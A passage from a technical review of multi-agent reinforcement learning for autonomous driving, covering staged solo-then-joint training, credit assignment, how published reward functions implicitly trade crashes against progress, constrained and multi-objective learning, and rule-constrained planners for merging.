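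The argument for this order depends on exploration, in which an agent tries actions whose value it does not yet know. Cars can learn to cooperate only from episodes in which they meet where cooperation is needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two untrained cars each reach the merge zone in 5 per cent of episodes, independently of each other. Both then get there in 0.25 per cent of episodes, or 125 out of 50,000. If solo training raises each car's rate to 90 per cent, both get there in 81 per cent, or 40,500 episodes. With four cars, all of them get there in about 6 episodes in a million before solo training and 66 per cent of episodes after it.

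In an example from Yang and colleagues, two agents have to swap ends on a four-by-three grid, and one must step aside. Agents that move at random follow a suitable pair of paths about 3 times in 100,000. Yang and colleagues put the chance at about 1 in 100 for agents that take their solo route half the time and move at random otherwise. Their formula seems to overstate this chance, because a step aside can only come from a random move in the right direction. Multiplying the probabilities of the eight moves gives about 2 in 1,000, still some 60 times the chance with purely random movement.

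They also describe an opposite danger. Agents that experiment where coordination has to be precise may collect so many penalties that they learn to avoid that spot, and then never reach their own goals either.

The argument depends on the cars having to find their way to the meeting point. A designer can remove much of the problem without any solo training by starting every episode at the merge.

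### Credit for another driver's success

Once the cars do meet, the next problem is credit assignment, which is hard when the whole team shares a single reward. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three robots sent to repair communication stations. If two do all the work while the third stands still, the third receives the same reward and learns to stand still again.

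Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*, found a related "lazy agent" problem. After one agent had learned something useful, a second agent's experiments tended to get in its way and lower the team's reward, so training discouraged the second agent from learning at all. Their remedy is a network that learns to split the team's value into a sum:

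Q(h¹, …, h^d, a¹, …, a^d) ≈ Q̃₁(h¹, a¹) + … + Q̃_d(h^d, a^d)

Each term depends only on one agent's observations h and action a. If every agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term, their actions together give the highest sum. QMIX, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues compared with CM3, generalises this idea.

In CM3, each agent has its own goal and its own reward, which allows a finer measurement. The credit function is the future reward that agent n can expect if agent m takes a particular action now:

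Q_n(s, a^m) = E[R₀ⁿ + γR₁ⁿ + γ²R₂ⁿ + … | s₀ = s, a₀^m = a^m]

Here, s is the situation on the road, Rⁿ is the reward for agent n's goal, and E is the average over everything that could follow if all agents keep their current policies. When n and m are different cars, the function measures how much car m's action is worth to car n.

Training then computes an advantage for each pair of agents:

A_{n,m}(s, **a**) = Q_n(s, **a**) − Σ_â π^m(â) Q_n(s, â)

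The first term is the value of the joint action **a** the agents took, measured for agent n's goal. The sum averages the credit function over the actions â that agent m could have taken, weighted by their probabilities. Agent m becomes more likely to repeat an action if the advantages for all the agents' goals add up to a positive number.

In another invented example, car 1 needs a gap, and car 2 slows down or holds its speed with equal probability. Car 1's expected reward is 9 if car 2 slows down and 3 if it holds its speed, whatever else happens. The average is 6, so car 1's reward contributes +3 to car 2's advantage for slowing down and −3 for holding its speed. A third car, far behind, has an expected reward of 8 in either case, so it contributes nothing.

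Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, in exact arithmetic, the average that the formula subtracts equals V_n(s), the plain value of the situation for agent n, whichever agent m is. The credit function therefore makes no difference if all the estimates are perfect, and any benefit must come from making learning easier for imperfect networks. To test this, they trained a version called QV, which subtracts V_n(s) directly. Its agents quickly learned to reach their own goals, but they collided often and did not maintain a cooperative solution.

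### Landmarks, checkers and a double merge

Yang and colleagues compared CM3 with independent actor-critic (IAC), COMA and QMIX, three methods that train all agents together from the start. In IAC, each agent learns from its own reward and observations. COMA compares an agent's action with the other actions the agent could have taken, but uses the group's total reward.

The first task was cooperative navigation, in which two or four round agents travel to assigned landmarks from positions that put them on collision courses. Each agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from its landmark and loses another point for a collision. CM3 converged more than 15,000 episodes before IAC, even counting its 1,000 episodes of solo practice. IAC eventually reached the same score, while QMIX and COMA converged to worse solutions.

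Checkers, a grid game adapted from Sunehag and colleagues, has 24 red and yellow squares. Agent A gains 1 for a red square and loses 0.5 for a yellow one, and the colours are reversed for agent B. Each agent has to clear the other's path, and the highest possible total is 24. CM3 reached that total 10,000 episodes sooner than COMA and QMIX, after 5,000 episodes of solo practice.

The double merge took place in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. Two cars travelled at about 30 metres per second (108 km/h) along 200 metres of four-lane road, and in most episodes they started side by side and had to cross paths. Every 0.2 seconds, each car could speed up, slow down, shift sideways by a quarter of a lane or do nothing. It earned a reward of up to 10 for finishing in its goal lane, and lost 1 for a collision and 10 for running out of time.

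QMIX, which has no solo stage, learned the manoeuvre as well as CM3 here, with final scores within the margin of error. COMA and IAC produced cars that drove straight on and never merged. Yang and colleagues explain that the starting positions already put the cars in a situation that required cooperation, so the main difficulty was credit assignment rather than exploration. Their only road experiment is therefore a weak test of the exploration argument.

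Yang and colleagues also tested the cars in heavy traffic controlled by SUMO, although the cars had trained in pairs on an empty road. Across four combinations of starting and goal lanes, CM3's pair scored 14.9 to 16.4 out of a possible 20, compared with 9.7 to 14.3 for IAC and 8.1 to 15.0 for COMA. The policy coped well with crowding, but the paper describes the added vehicles as "minimally-interactive", so the test involved little new negotiation.

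### Testing the order of training

Yang and colleagues tested staged training most directly by comparing CM3 with a version called "Direct". Direct used the complete second-stage network, including the credit function, but was trained from random weights with all the agents present from the first episode. The tasks and rewards were the same. CM3 learned faster and more steadily than Direct in all five settings, which were three navigation layouts, the double merge and Checkers.

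This is much better evidence than the comparison with rival methods. CM3 and Direct finish with identical architectures and use the same update rule, so a larger network or a better way of assigning credit cannot explain the gap. The solo stage also added little training. It lasted 1,000 episodes before 80,000 multi-agent episodes in navigation, 2,500 before 50,000 in the double merge, and 5,000 before 50,000 in Checkers. Each solo episode also takes less computation, because it involves one agent and a smaller network.

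However, Direct also differed from CM3 in how much its agents acted at random. Both versions replace a share of the policy's choices with random actions, and the share falls as training goes on. The settings that Yang and colleagues list in their appendix are far apart:

| Task | Random share in CM3's second stage | Random share in Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 50% to 5% over 20,000 episodes | 100% to 5% over 80,000 episodes |
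| Double merge | 50% to 5% over 1,000 episodes | 50% to 5% over 40,000 episodes |
| Checkers | 50% to 10% over 1,000 episodes | 100% to 10% over 10,000 episodes |

After 20,000 episodes of navigation, CM3's agents chose 5 per cent of their actions at random, while Direct's agents chose about 76 per cent at random. Agents that move mostly at random see little coordinated behaviour to learn from, so some of Direct's delay may come from its exploration schedule rather than its lack of a solo stage.

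The difference in exploration settings is defensible, since a network with random weights needs more exploration than one that can already drive, and Yang and colleagues tuned the settings by hand. The shorter schedule may therefore be one of the benefits of solo training. But the experiment doesn't separate this benefit from the effect of the schedule itself. That would have required a run of Direct with CM3's settings.

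The same difference affects other results. In navigation, IAC fell 15,000 episodes behind while using Direct's slow schedule. In Checkers, COMA and QMIX reduced their random actions over 10,000 episodes, the same length as CM3's lead. In the double merge, the QV version followed the 40,000-episode schedule, so the evidence for the credit function is weaker there too. QMIX used the same slow schedule and still matched CM3.

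Even with matched schedules, a comparison with Direct would not show why solo practice helps. The first stage gives the policy a head start, gives the critic one too, and lets both learn from fewer inputs, all of which Direct lacks.

The experiments were also small, with three runs each, at most four agents and, for the cars, policy layers of 32 or 64 units. Yang and colleagues mostly compare speed of learning in episodes. In computing time, a full training run on the double merge took about 9,600 seconds for CM3 and 6,300 for QMIX. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how quickly an agent will learn from reward, so a faster method does not refute their hypothesis. Driving policies trained by self-play on far more experience have since learned without a solo stage.

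### Habits learned on an empty road

A car that trains alone learns to drive as if the road were always clear. In the double merge, its best solo policy is to move to its target lane as soon as it can, which may cause a collision once there is another car. In Checkers, the coloured squares alternate, so an agent alone can hardly collect its own colour without stepping on the other. Both habits have to change in the second stage, and CM3's agents did change them, perhaps helped by the return to 50 per cent random actions at the start of that stage.

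Agents can fail to unlearn their early habits. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment outside driving, in which agents practised exploring a space before they received a task. When each agent practised for its own objective and episodes were short, the practice was "even harmful" to later learning. The agents had become so used to the places they could reach without coordinating that their policies were almost deterministic, which left them little variety to learn from. Practising for an objective that combined the agents' experience sped up later learning. Unlike CM3's agents, these had no goals during practice, so the result is more a warning about fixed habits than a counterexample to CM3.

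One way to avoid unlearning is to freeze the solo policy after the first stage. Mohseni-Kabir, Isele and Fujimura (2019) do this in *Interaction-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents with Individual Goals*, then train a second network and add its output to that of the solo policy. All three did this work at Honda, and Isele and Fujimura had also been part of the CM3 team. They tested the method on a double lane change and on robots with crossing paths, and compared it with joint training using an algorithm that also gives each agent information about what the others are doing. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which every agent reached its goal. In the last column, the agents met partners from separate training runs.

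| Task | Joint training | Solo policy first | Solo first, unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, fixed goals | 97.9 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Lane change, random starts and goals | 0 | 94.3 | 69.2 |
| Two robots crossing | 36.9 | 91.0 | 77.1 |
| Three robots crossing | 0 | 88.0 | 68.9 |

Training in stages barely helped in the easy lane change but helped greatly in the harder one, where joint training taught one car to succeed and the other only to avoid crashing. Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues think that agents training together tend to learn one after the other. The first to make progress settles on a mediocre policy, the second adapts to it, and both get stuck. In the easy lane change, jointly trained cars learned a convention in which the same car always waited, while cars that had practised alone gave way to each other more flexibly.

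The two methods differ in algorithm and network as well as in training order, so these large gaps cannot be attributed to staging alone. The last column also shows that, even after solo practice, agents learn to coordinate with particular partners. In the harder lane change, their success rate fell by 25 points when those partners changed.

Another approach is to include other vehicles from the beginning. In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), the learner spends 20,000 episodes among scripted cars, then 50,000 among eight learners that all start from the resulting policy. The learner has to follow the rules of the road in the first stage, so it has less to unlearn. But it may come to depend on the scripted drivers' behavior, as Valiente and colleagues' cars apparently did after training among drivers who always gave way.

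Skipping the second stage seems riskier. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares merging policies in 100 scenarios from recorded human traffic. A policy trained with multiple agents had no collisions, while one trained with a single agent had some.

### Staged training in 2025 and 2026

Designers still divide training this way. The cars in *CoMoCAVs* (2025) first learn to reach and hold a given lane, and then a separate module learns to choose the lane. Racing drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begin training with opponents they cannot see or hit. Some simulated football players also train in stages.

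The broadest recent test covers robot navigation and pathfinding rather than road traffic. *MATES* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) freezes a solo policy and trains a small adapter in front of it. The adapter uses information about neighbouring agents to alter what the solo policy observes. An agent might steer around a neighbour because the adapter has shifted the apparent position of the agent's own goal. During multi-agent training, the method adjusts 3.5 to 7.3 per cent as many parameters as full training does.

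Abboud and Gal compare this with training from scratch and with fine-tuning the whole solo network, which is closer to CM3. In the abstract, they claim that MATES consistently beats training from scratch, but in the results section they claim only that it performs competitively and that no baseline dominates everywhere. That supports staging much less strongly than CM3's curves do. They also ran a control that CM3 lacked, replacing the trained solo network with a frozen random one. The adapter then recovered only limited performance, so the gain came from the skill learned in solo training and not just from the two-part design. They trained with up to 64 agents, far more than Yang and colleagues did.

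Designers can also make useful encounters more frequent while keeping all the cars on the road. *CoopDistill* (2026) finds the scenes in which vehicles block each other and gives them a growing share of training, without changing the reward. Because the cars never train alone, they do not form habits suited to an empty road. Shah and colleagues object to solo training for a related reason: an agent that has finished its own part may stand in another's way. Their method trains the agents together, tries different divisions of the task during training, and keeps those that work, so the designer does not have to choose one in advance.

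*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) provides the closest recent comparison of staged and joint training in multi-vehicle driving. A central network observes all the vehicles and broadcasts four numbers, which each car combines with its own position and speed to decide whether to accelerate or slow down. Lifshits and colleagues trained the system with one learning vehicle until it converged, then added two more. The resulting system had no collisions in 100 test episodes, while a similar system trained in a single phase had a success rate of 80 per cent.

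The difference favours staging, but Lifshits and colleagues did not design the comparison to test staging. The single-phase figure comes from an experiment on how many numbers the central network should send, and they say the two experiments used different training configurations. They also used one fixed random seed and tested on the same 72 intersection set-ups they trained on. Their reward also differed from CM3's. A car lost 300 for a collision and gained 50 for a successful crossing, whereas a car in CM3's double merge lost 1 for a collision and could still gain 10 by finishing in the right lane.

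## How a single reward weighs crashes against progress

A reward that combines a penalty for crashes with a bonus for progress determines how much progress offsets a crash. In CM3's double merge, a car that collided once and still finished in its goal lane could score 9, while a car that hit nothing but ran out of time lost 10. This gives an agent an incentive to prefer a collision to a delay, though Yang and colleagues presumably didn't think a collision was better.

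In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues calculated this exchange rate for other researchers' published reward functions. The team came from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI. They analysed the reward functions without training any cars, so their results don't depend on how well an algorithm learns.

### The crash rate that a reward accepts

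The method compares three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the last it stays parked. Nearly everyone would rank success above staying parked, and staying parked above the crash. If G is the total reward for a trip, there should then be some probability of success, p, at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked:

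G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

A car with this success rate completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and covers another half trip before the crash itself. So the reward is indifferent between driving and parking at

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a car earns +1 per kilometre, −100 per crash and 0 for staying parked. On a one-kilometre trip, success is worth 1 and a crash halfway is worth 0.5 − 100 = −99.5. Driving and staying parked therefore earn the same on average when the probability of success, p, is 99.5/100.5, or about 0.99. That is 99.5 successful trips per crash, or 100 km including the half trip that ends in the crash. More directly, a car that averages D kilometres per crash earns D − 100 from one crash to the next, so driving is better than staying parked when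 D is greater than 100.

If careful driving takes no extra time, the car still earns most by never crashing, so this threshold does not predict how often the trained car will crash. The exchange rate matters when safety and progress conflict. Under the same reward, a careful car that covers 50 km in an hour and crashes once per 10,000 km earns 50 − 0.5 = 49.5 an hour on average. A hasty car that covers 60 km and crashes once per 1,000 km earns 60 − 6 = 54. Training should therefore favour the hasty car, although it crashes ten times as often per kilometre.

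### What the published rewards accepted

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers. Collisions seemed impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine rewards to test.

Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway than to one that stayed parked. Under such a reward, no crash rate is high enough to make staying parked the better choice. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply, but the others were meant for ordinary driving. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA gave 1 point per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculated that total damage to the car subtracted 0.00002 points and leaving the lane subtracted another 2. A crash halfway along a one-kilometre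 route scored about 501, against 0 for staying parked.

The remaining two rewards rank the trips in the right order, so each has a break-even crash rate. One trained a car to cross an intersection, and the other to drive through a crowd.

| | Intersection | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed trip length | 20 m | 40 m |
| Total for a successful trip | 0.8 | −31.4 |
| Total for staying put until time runs out | −1 | −120 |
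| Total for a crash halfway | −10.1 | about −2,342 |
| Successful trips per crash at break-even | 5.1 | 25.1 |
| Distance per crash at break-even | 0.11 km | 1.02 km |

(The appendix to the study prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd. That looks like a slip, because the reward's formula and the final result of 1.02 km both correspond to −2,342.)

At the intersection, a car that crashed on about one crossing in six would still earn a favorable reward overall. Both rewards also penalize the car for every moment it waits, which makes a risky trip score better relative to waiting.

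Knox and colleagues compare these results with crashes that American drivers have reported to the police. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, who by their estimate drives about 2,000 km per crash. Even the strictest reward, the one for the crowd, would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as that. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk of a crash by 37, so a sober driver of the same age should drive about 75,000 km per crash, and drivers aged 50 to 60 drive even further.

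The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge. The police never hear about many minor bumps, and both simulated tasks take place where collisions are most likely. The crowd reward also penalises a crash by the square of the car's speed, and the car averaged only about 5 km/h. At 30 km/h, the break-even point would be roughly 25 km per crash. That is much stricter, but the drunk teenager still drives about 80 times as far per crash.

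### The price of a human-level crash rate

In the example with +1 per kilometre, a designer who wants a given safety record must set the crash penalty to that record's number of kilometres per crash. For the sober teenager's record, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 75,000. The careful car would then earn 50 − 375 = −325 an hour and the hasty one −4,440, so both would do better to stay parked until they had learned to drive more safely.

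The intersection reward would need a much larger change. A successful crossing is worth 1.8 points more than waiting, and 75,000 km contains 3.75 million crossings of 20 metres, so the crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to nearly 7 million. A penalty this large can teach a learner never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it during training.

Few designers seem to have done this arithmetic. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way suits the algorithm and length of training the designer used, but nobody knows what it will encourage when a stronger algorithm trains on it for longer.

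The crash rate is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Another is whether the reward includes shaping, which they were confident they had found in 13 of the 19 publications. One reward, for example, penalised every lane change, even though a driver may need to change lane to give a pedestrian more room. Shaping can be harmless if the designer uses a method that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but none of the papers they examined in detail described such a guarantee. They also warn against leaving out an outcome that matters, such as passengers' comfort, and against counting the same damage twice.

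*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes a weighted sum of terms as the typical reward. The benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) includes two driving policies with the same architecture but different rewards, and the weight on collisions is 0.5 in one and 3.0 in the other. Designers can't count on a larger penalty to make cars safer. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) raised the penalty for several algorithms on multi-vehicle driving tasks and found no trend in the success rate.

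Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the weights no longer come from tuning. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1 to a passenger, a reward in dollars would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. People can still dispute both numbers, but they can see what each one represents.

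### Whether any single number would do

Vamplew and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than badly chosen weights. They note that the reward in Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is a scalar, meaning a single number. But they argue that an agent outside a board game usually has several conflicting objectives. A self-driving car, for example, should save time and energy but also avoid harming its occupants, other people, animals and property. A scalar reward must either combine these objectives or leave out all but one.

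Silver and colleagues had already allowed for weighted combinations, and wrote that a scalar can also capture how an agent balances the present against the future and whether it seeks or avoids risk. For instance, a designer who dislikes risk can penalise the second crash in a month far more heavily than the first. Silver and colleagues considered multi-objective learning a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

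They accept that a designer can add up weighted objectives, but their third premise is that a weighted sum cannot reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose there are three policies, each scored out of 10 for speed and for safety. A fast one scores 10 and 0, a cautious one scores 0 and 10, and a balanced one scores 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to 1, either the fast or the cautious policy gets at least 5, while the balanced one always gets 4. No weighting will select the balanced policy, even though it is the only one that suits a passenger who insists on at least 3 for both.

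This is a problem for weighted sums, but not for every scalar reward. The designer could use the lower of the two scores at the end of the trip as the reward, which is still a single number and would favor the balanced policy. The example also depends on what people care about. A car that tossed a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive fast or cautiously would average 5 on both scales and beat the balanced policy on average, but passengers who care about every trip would be right to refuse it.

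The fourth premise is harder to answer. Some preferences are lexicographic, which means that they rank options by a first objective and use a second only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent such an ordering in general. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines a "safety first" preference under which any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe option. This breaks the continuity axiom of utility theory, which guarantees that some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. Knox and colleagues' p describes such a gamble, so under a safety-first preference there is no break-even crash rate, and no finite penalty is large enough. The agent needs two numbers for each option, the probability of staying safe and the ordinary reward, and it compares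 rewards only when the probabilities are equal.

For driving, however, the objection is weaker than it seems. Every trip carries some risk of a crash, so a car that strictly put safety first would never drive. People drive, and governments let them, which suggests that they accept some crash rate in return for getting around, and a scalar reward can express that trade-off. A strict order of priority makes more sense for lower-level choices, such as between two manoeuvres that are equally safe and differ only in speed.

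Vamplew and colleagues' remaining premises are that designers can't be expected to specify the right trade-off at the first attempt, that priorities change, and that the engineers who build a car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers. An agent with a single reward cannot easily adapt when the trade-off changes, because it never learned about the objectives separately. After an accident, the only explanation available is that its action had the highest expected reward. With separate objectives, its overseers could find out which objective it had sacrificed for another, and adjust the balance without retraining it.

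Knox and colleagues' findings support this part of the argument but provide almost no evidence on the rest. The designers had failed to choose a penalty that would have let a scalar reward express a human-level crash rate at the intersection or in the crowd. Silver and colleagues' reply covers only what a scalar can express, so it doesn't help designers find the weights.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that agents that have to work together may want different things, so they need a compromise that all of them accept. In a one-off game with a single reward per player, a Nash equilibrium always exists, but with several rewards per player it may not. Keeping the objectives separate therefore has a drawback too, because two cars at a merge may have no stable arrangement to settle into.

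### Setting a limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the acceptable level of harm directly. The agent receives a reward r and a separate safety cost c, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It then looks for the policy π with

the highest E[Σ γᵗ r_t], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

where E again stands for an average and d is the limit. The designer no longer has to guess a penalty and work out which crash rate it implies.

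The usual way to solve this brings a penalty back, but leaves the algorithm to find it. If J_R is the expected reward and J_C the expected cost, the agent maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of a unit of cost. While the cost exceeds the limit, training raises λ, and when the cost falls below it, training lowers λ again. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one policy with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12, and another with a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first. If the limit is 8, only the second is allowed, and it becomes the better choice once λ passes 20/7, or about 2.9.

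The limit also has a weakness, because it applies only to the average. An agent could use the higher-cost policy on three trips in seven and the lower-cost one on the rest. Its average cost would be 8 and its average reward about 78.6, which is better than 70. It would meet the limit while driving too dangerously on 43 per cent of its trips. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one remedy, a multiplier that varies with the situation, so that training penalises danger wherever it occurs and safe stretches of road can't offset it.

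If the collision limit is zero, the multiplier keeps rising as long as any collisions remain, so programmers often cap it. According to *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cap turns the target of zero collisions back into a trade-off between safety and performance.

Early results with several vehicles were encouraging but small in scale. Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, trained two cars to merge, one as leader and the other responding to it. Each car earned points for keeping to a target speed and a bonus for finishing, with a larger bonus for the car that finished first. Collisions counted as a separate cost, and each car chose only among actions whose predicted cost stayed within its limit. After training converged, the cars had no collisions, while cars trained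 with a similar leader-and-follower method without the constraint still crashed about 10 per cent of the time.

In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) study a harder version, in which several learning cars merge among simulated human drivers. As in Toghi and colleagues' study, each car chooses from five manoeuvres. The team's reward is the sum of all the learning cars' rewards, but the safety limit applies to each car individually, so faster traffic for the group can't make up for one car's crashes. The safety cost counts both collisions and near misses, which are measured by the time left before a car would hit the vehicle in front or be hit from behind. During training, the method estimates how much avoidable risk each car's action creates and requires larger corrections from the cars that create more of it. It accepts a change to the policy only if the estimated costs stay within the limits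 by a margin.

In dense traffic, CARGO raised the success rate from 18.67 per cent for the best competing method to 31.00 per cent, and cut the crash rate by 56.23 per cent compared with the safest competitor. More than two thirds of the episodes still didn't succeed, and many ended with neither a crash nor a merge. A safety limit can't make a car find a gap, and a car that never merges may satisfy it easily. The constraint is also only one part of the method, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to it. CARGO's designers still have to choose weights. Its reward contains terms for speed, following distance and late merging, and it penalises collisions that the safety cost already counts, a kind of duplication that Knox and colleagues warn about.

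*SafeDiSTL* (2026) shows more clearly what a constraint adds, though in a navigation task rather than in driving. Agents had to reach their goals while staying connected to each other. A standard multi-agent version of PPO reached the goals in 51 per cent of episodes but kept to the constraint in under 1 per cent. A constrained version, which used a Lagrange multiplier, reached the goals about as often, at 53 per cent, and kept to the constraint in 57 per cent of episodes, though it still broke it in the other 43 per cent.

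Multi-objective learning, which Vamplew and colleagues favour, postpones the choice of weights. The agent learns about each objective separately, and someone decides how to balance them once the options are known. Pathare (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained a policy for lorries that takes the desired balance between safety, energy cost and driver cost as an input, so an operator can change the driving style without retraining the policy. The operator still has to decide how much delay to accept for a lower risk of collision, and Knox and colleagues note that most of their checks apply to that decision too.

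## Learned manoeuvres under fixed safety rules

A designer who can't find a workable penalty for crashes can take safety out of the reward. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), all at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed this in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* for cars that have to negotiate with other drivers. In their layered policy, a neural network learns what the car should try to do, such as letting one neighbour pass and getting ahead of another. A planner that doesn't learn then works out the path, excluding any that breaks a fixed safety rule.

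### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a reward can't make crashes rare enough without making learning impractical. Suppose a trip returns −r if it ends in an accident, which happens with probability p, and between −1 and 1 otherwise. Accidents then contribute −pr to the average return. For this to outweigh the rest of the reward, pr has to be well above 1, so r has to be far larger than 1/p. Most of the rewards Knox and colleagues examined had crash penalties far smaller than this.

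But a large r makes the return vary enormously between trips. The variance of the return R is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first term, and the average return can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

which is about pr² when p is small and r is at least 1/p.

With an accident probability of one in a million and a penalty of 10 million, ten times 1/p, pr² is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴, or 100 million, and the term to subtract is only about 121. The standard deviation is therefore about 10,000, although trips without an accident differ by at most 2 points. An average over N trips has a typical error of 10,000/√N, so estimating the mean return to within 0.1 takes about 10 billion trips, or 69 million hours of driving at 25 seconds a trip. That precision is reasonable because, if a completed merge is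 worth 1 and a missed one −1, completing five more merges in every hundred raises the average by exactly 0.1.

Training also needs more than this one average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a policy gradient method, which changes the network's weights in the direction

R × Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

averaged over a batch of trips. This makes the actions a_t more likely in the situations s_t if the trip went well, and less likely if it went badly. It doesn't require the current scene to contain everything that determines what other drivers will do next, an assumption behind methods that learn a Q function. But in the example, 99 batches of 10,000 trips out of 100 contain no accident at all, so they can only teach the car to merge more briskly. In the remaining batch, one trip carries ten million times the weight of any other. Subtracting a typical return from R, a standard way to reduce variance,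 doesn't help much, because the typical return is then just as hard to estimate.

The calculation holds for a learner that samples ordinary trips and finds out about danger only by crashing, but a designer can change both conditions. If the simulator makes accidents 1,000 times as frequent, and training gives each one a thousandth of the weight to compensate, the variance falls to about 100,000 and 10 million trips are enough. With a penalty for near misses, like the one in CARGO, the learner finds out about danger well before a crash. The variance argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on rare crashes, but a weaker reason to keep safety out of learning entirely.

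### A double merge, step by step

The test case, as in CM3, is a double merge, where vehicles enter a shared stretch of road from the left and the right, and some from each side have to cross to the other. A car that fails to cross in time leaves on the wrong side. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a merge area 100 metres long, and cars start preparing 300 metres before it. At 16 metres per second (58 km/h) and ten decisions a second, the whole manoeuvre takes about 250 decisions.

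An option graph divides a manoeuvre into a hierarchy of small choices, each with its own policy. For example, a car in lane 2 has to reach lane 3, where car B is slightly ahead of it and car C is some way behind B. The first choice is whether the car is already in the merge area or still preparing for it, and the next is whether to stay in lane or move left or right. If it decides to move, it can "go", "stay" or "push", which means driving on the lane marking to claim a gap that hasn't opened yet. C is close, so the merging car pushes. It then chooses to slow down a little. Finally, it decides for each neighbour in turn whether to give way, take the way or just keep its distance. It gives way to B and takes the way from C.

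Together, these choices form what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call desires. Here, the desires are a speed of 14 metres per second, a lateral position of 2.5 (the marking between lanes 2 and 3), "give way" for B and "take way" for C. With eight neighbours, there would be 7 × 3⁸ = 45,927 combinations of position and labels for each target speed. The graph replaces a single choice among all these combinations with a series of choices, each between a few options.

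It also shortens the period over which the learner has to judge an action. Once the car has decided to change lane and go, the learner can see within two or three seconds whether giving way to B was sensible, so it judges that action over 20 to 30 decisions instead of 250. The car can make higher-level choices, such as whether to change lane at all, once a second. The variance of the updates grows with the number of decisions in an episode, so both measures reduce it.

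The planner then looks for a path for the next second, made up of ten points 0.1 seconds apart. It adds up costs for missing the target speed, straying from the chosen lateral position and disregarding the labels. If the other car reaches the point where the paths cross at step j and our car reaches it at step i, the cost of not giving way is

max(0, 0.5 + 0.1 × (j − i))

If B arrives at step 3 and our car at step 6, the cost is 0.2. If our car arrives at step 8 or later, there is no cost, because it arrives at least half a second after B. For C, i and j swap places.

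The hard constraints limit which paths the planner may consider. A path can't leave the roadway or come close to a point that another car will occupy at nearly the same moment. This rules out arriving right behind B, however much time it would save. If the network chooses to go ahead of C when there isn't room, the planner must choose a path that satisfies the constraints but fulfils the desire less well.

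The designers specified the possible manoeuvres, the costs and the constraints, but the network learns a good deal of the coordination, including whom to yield to and when to push ahead.

### What the demonstration established

The car in the experiment observed the position, speed and heading of every vehicle within 100 metres. Its reward depended on success at the merge, a smooth ride and the comfort of people in the other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained it to imitate human drivers. Recordings show the path a driver took but not the choices behind it, so they inferred some choices from the outcome, such as which car ended up ahead. For the other choices, they trained the graph to make the human's path as probable as possible. They then used self-play in a simulator that also relied on imitation. They split the simulated cars into two groups, trained one while the other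 stayed fixed, and swapped the roles over ten rounds.

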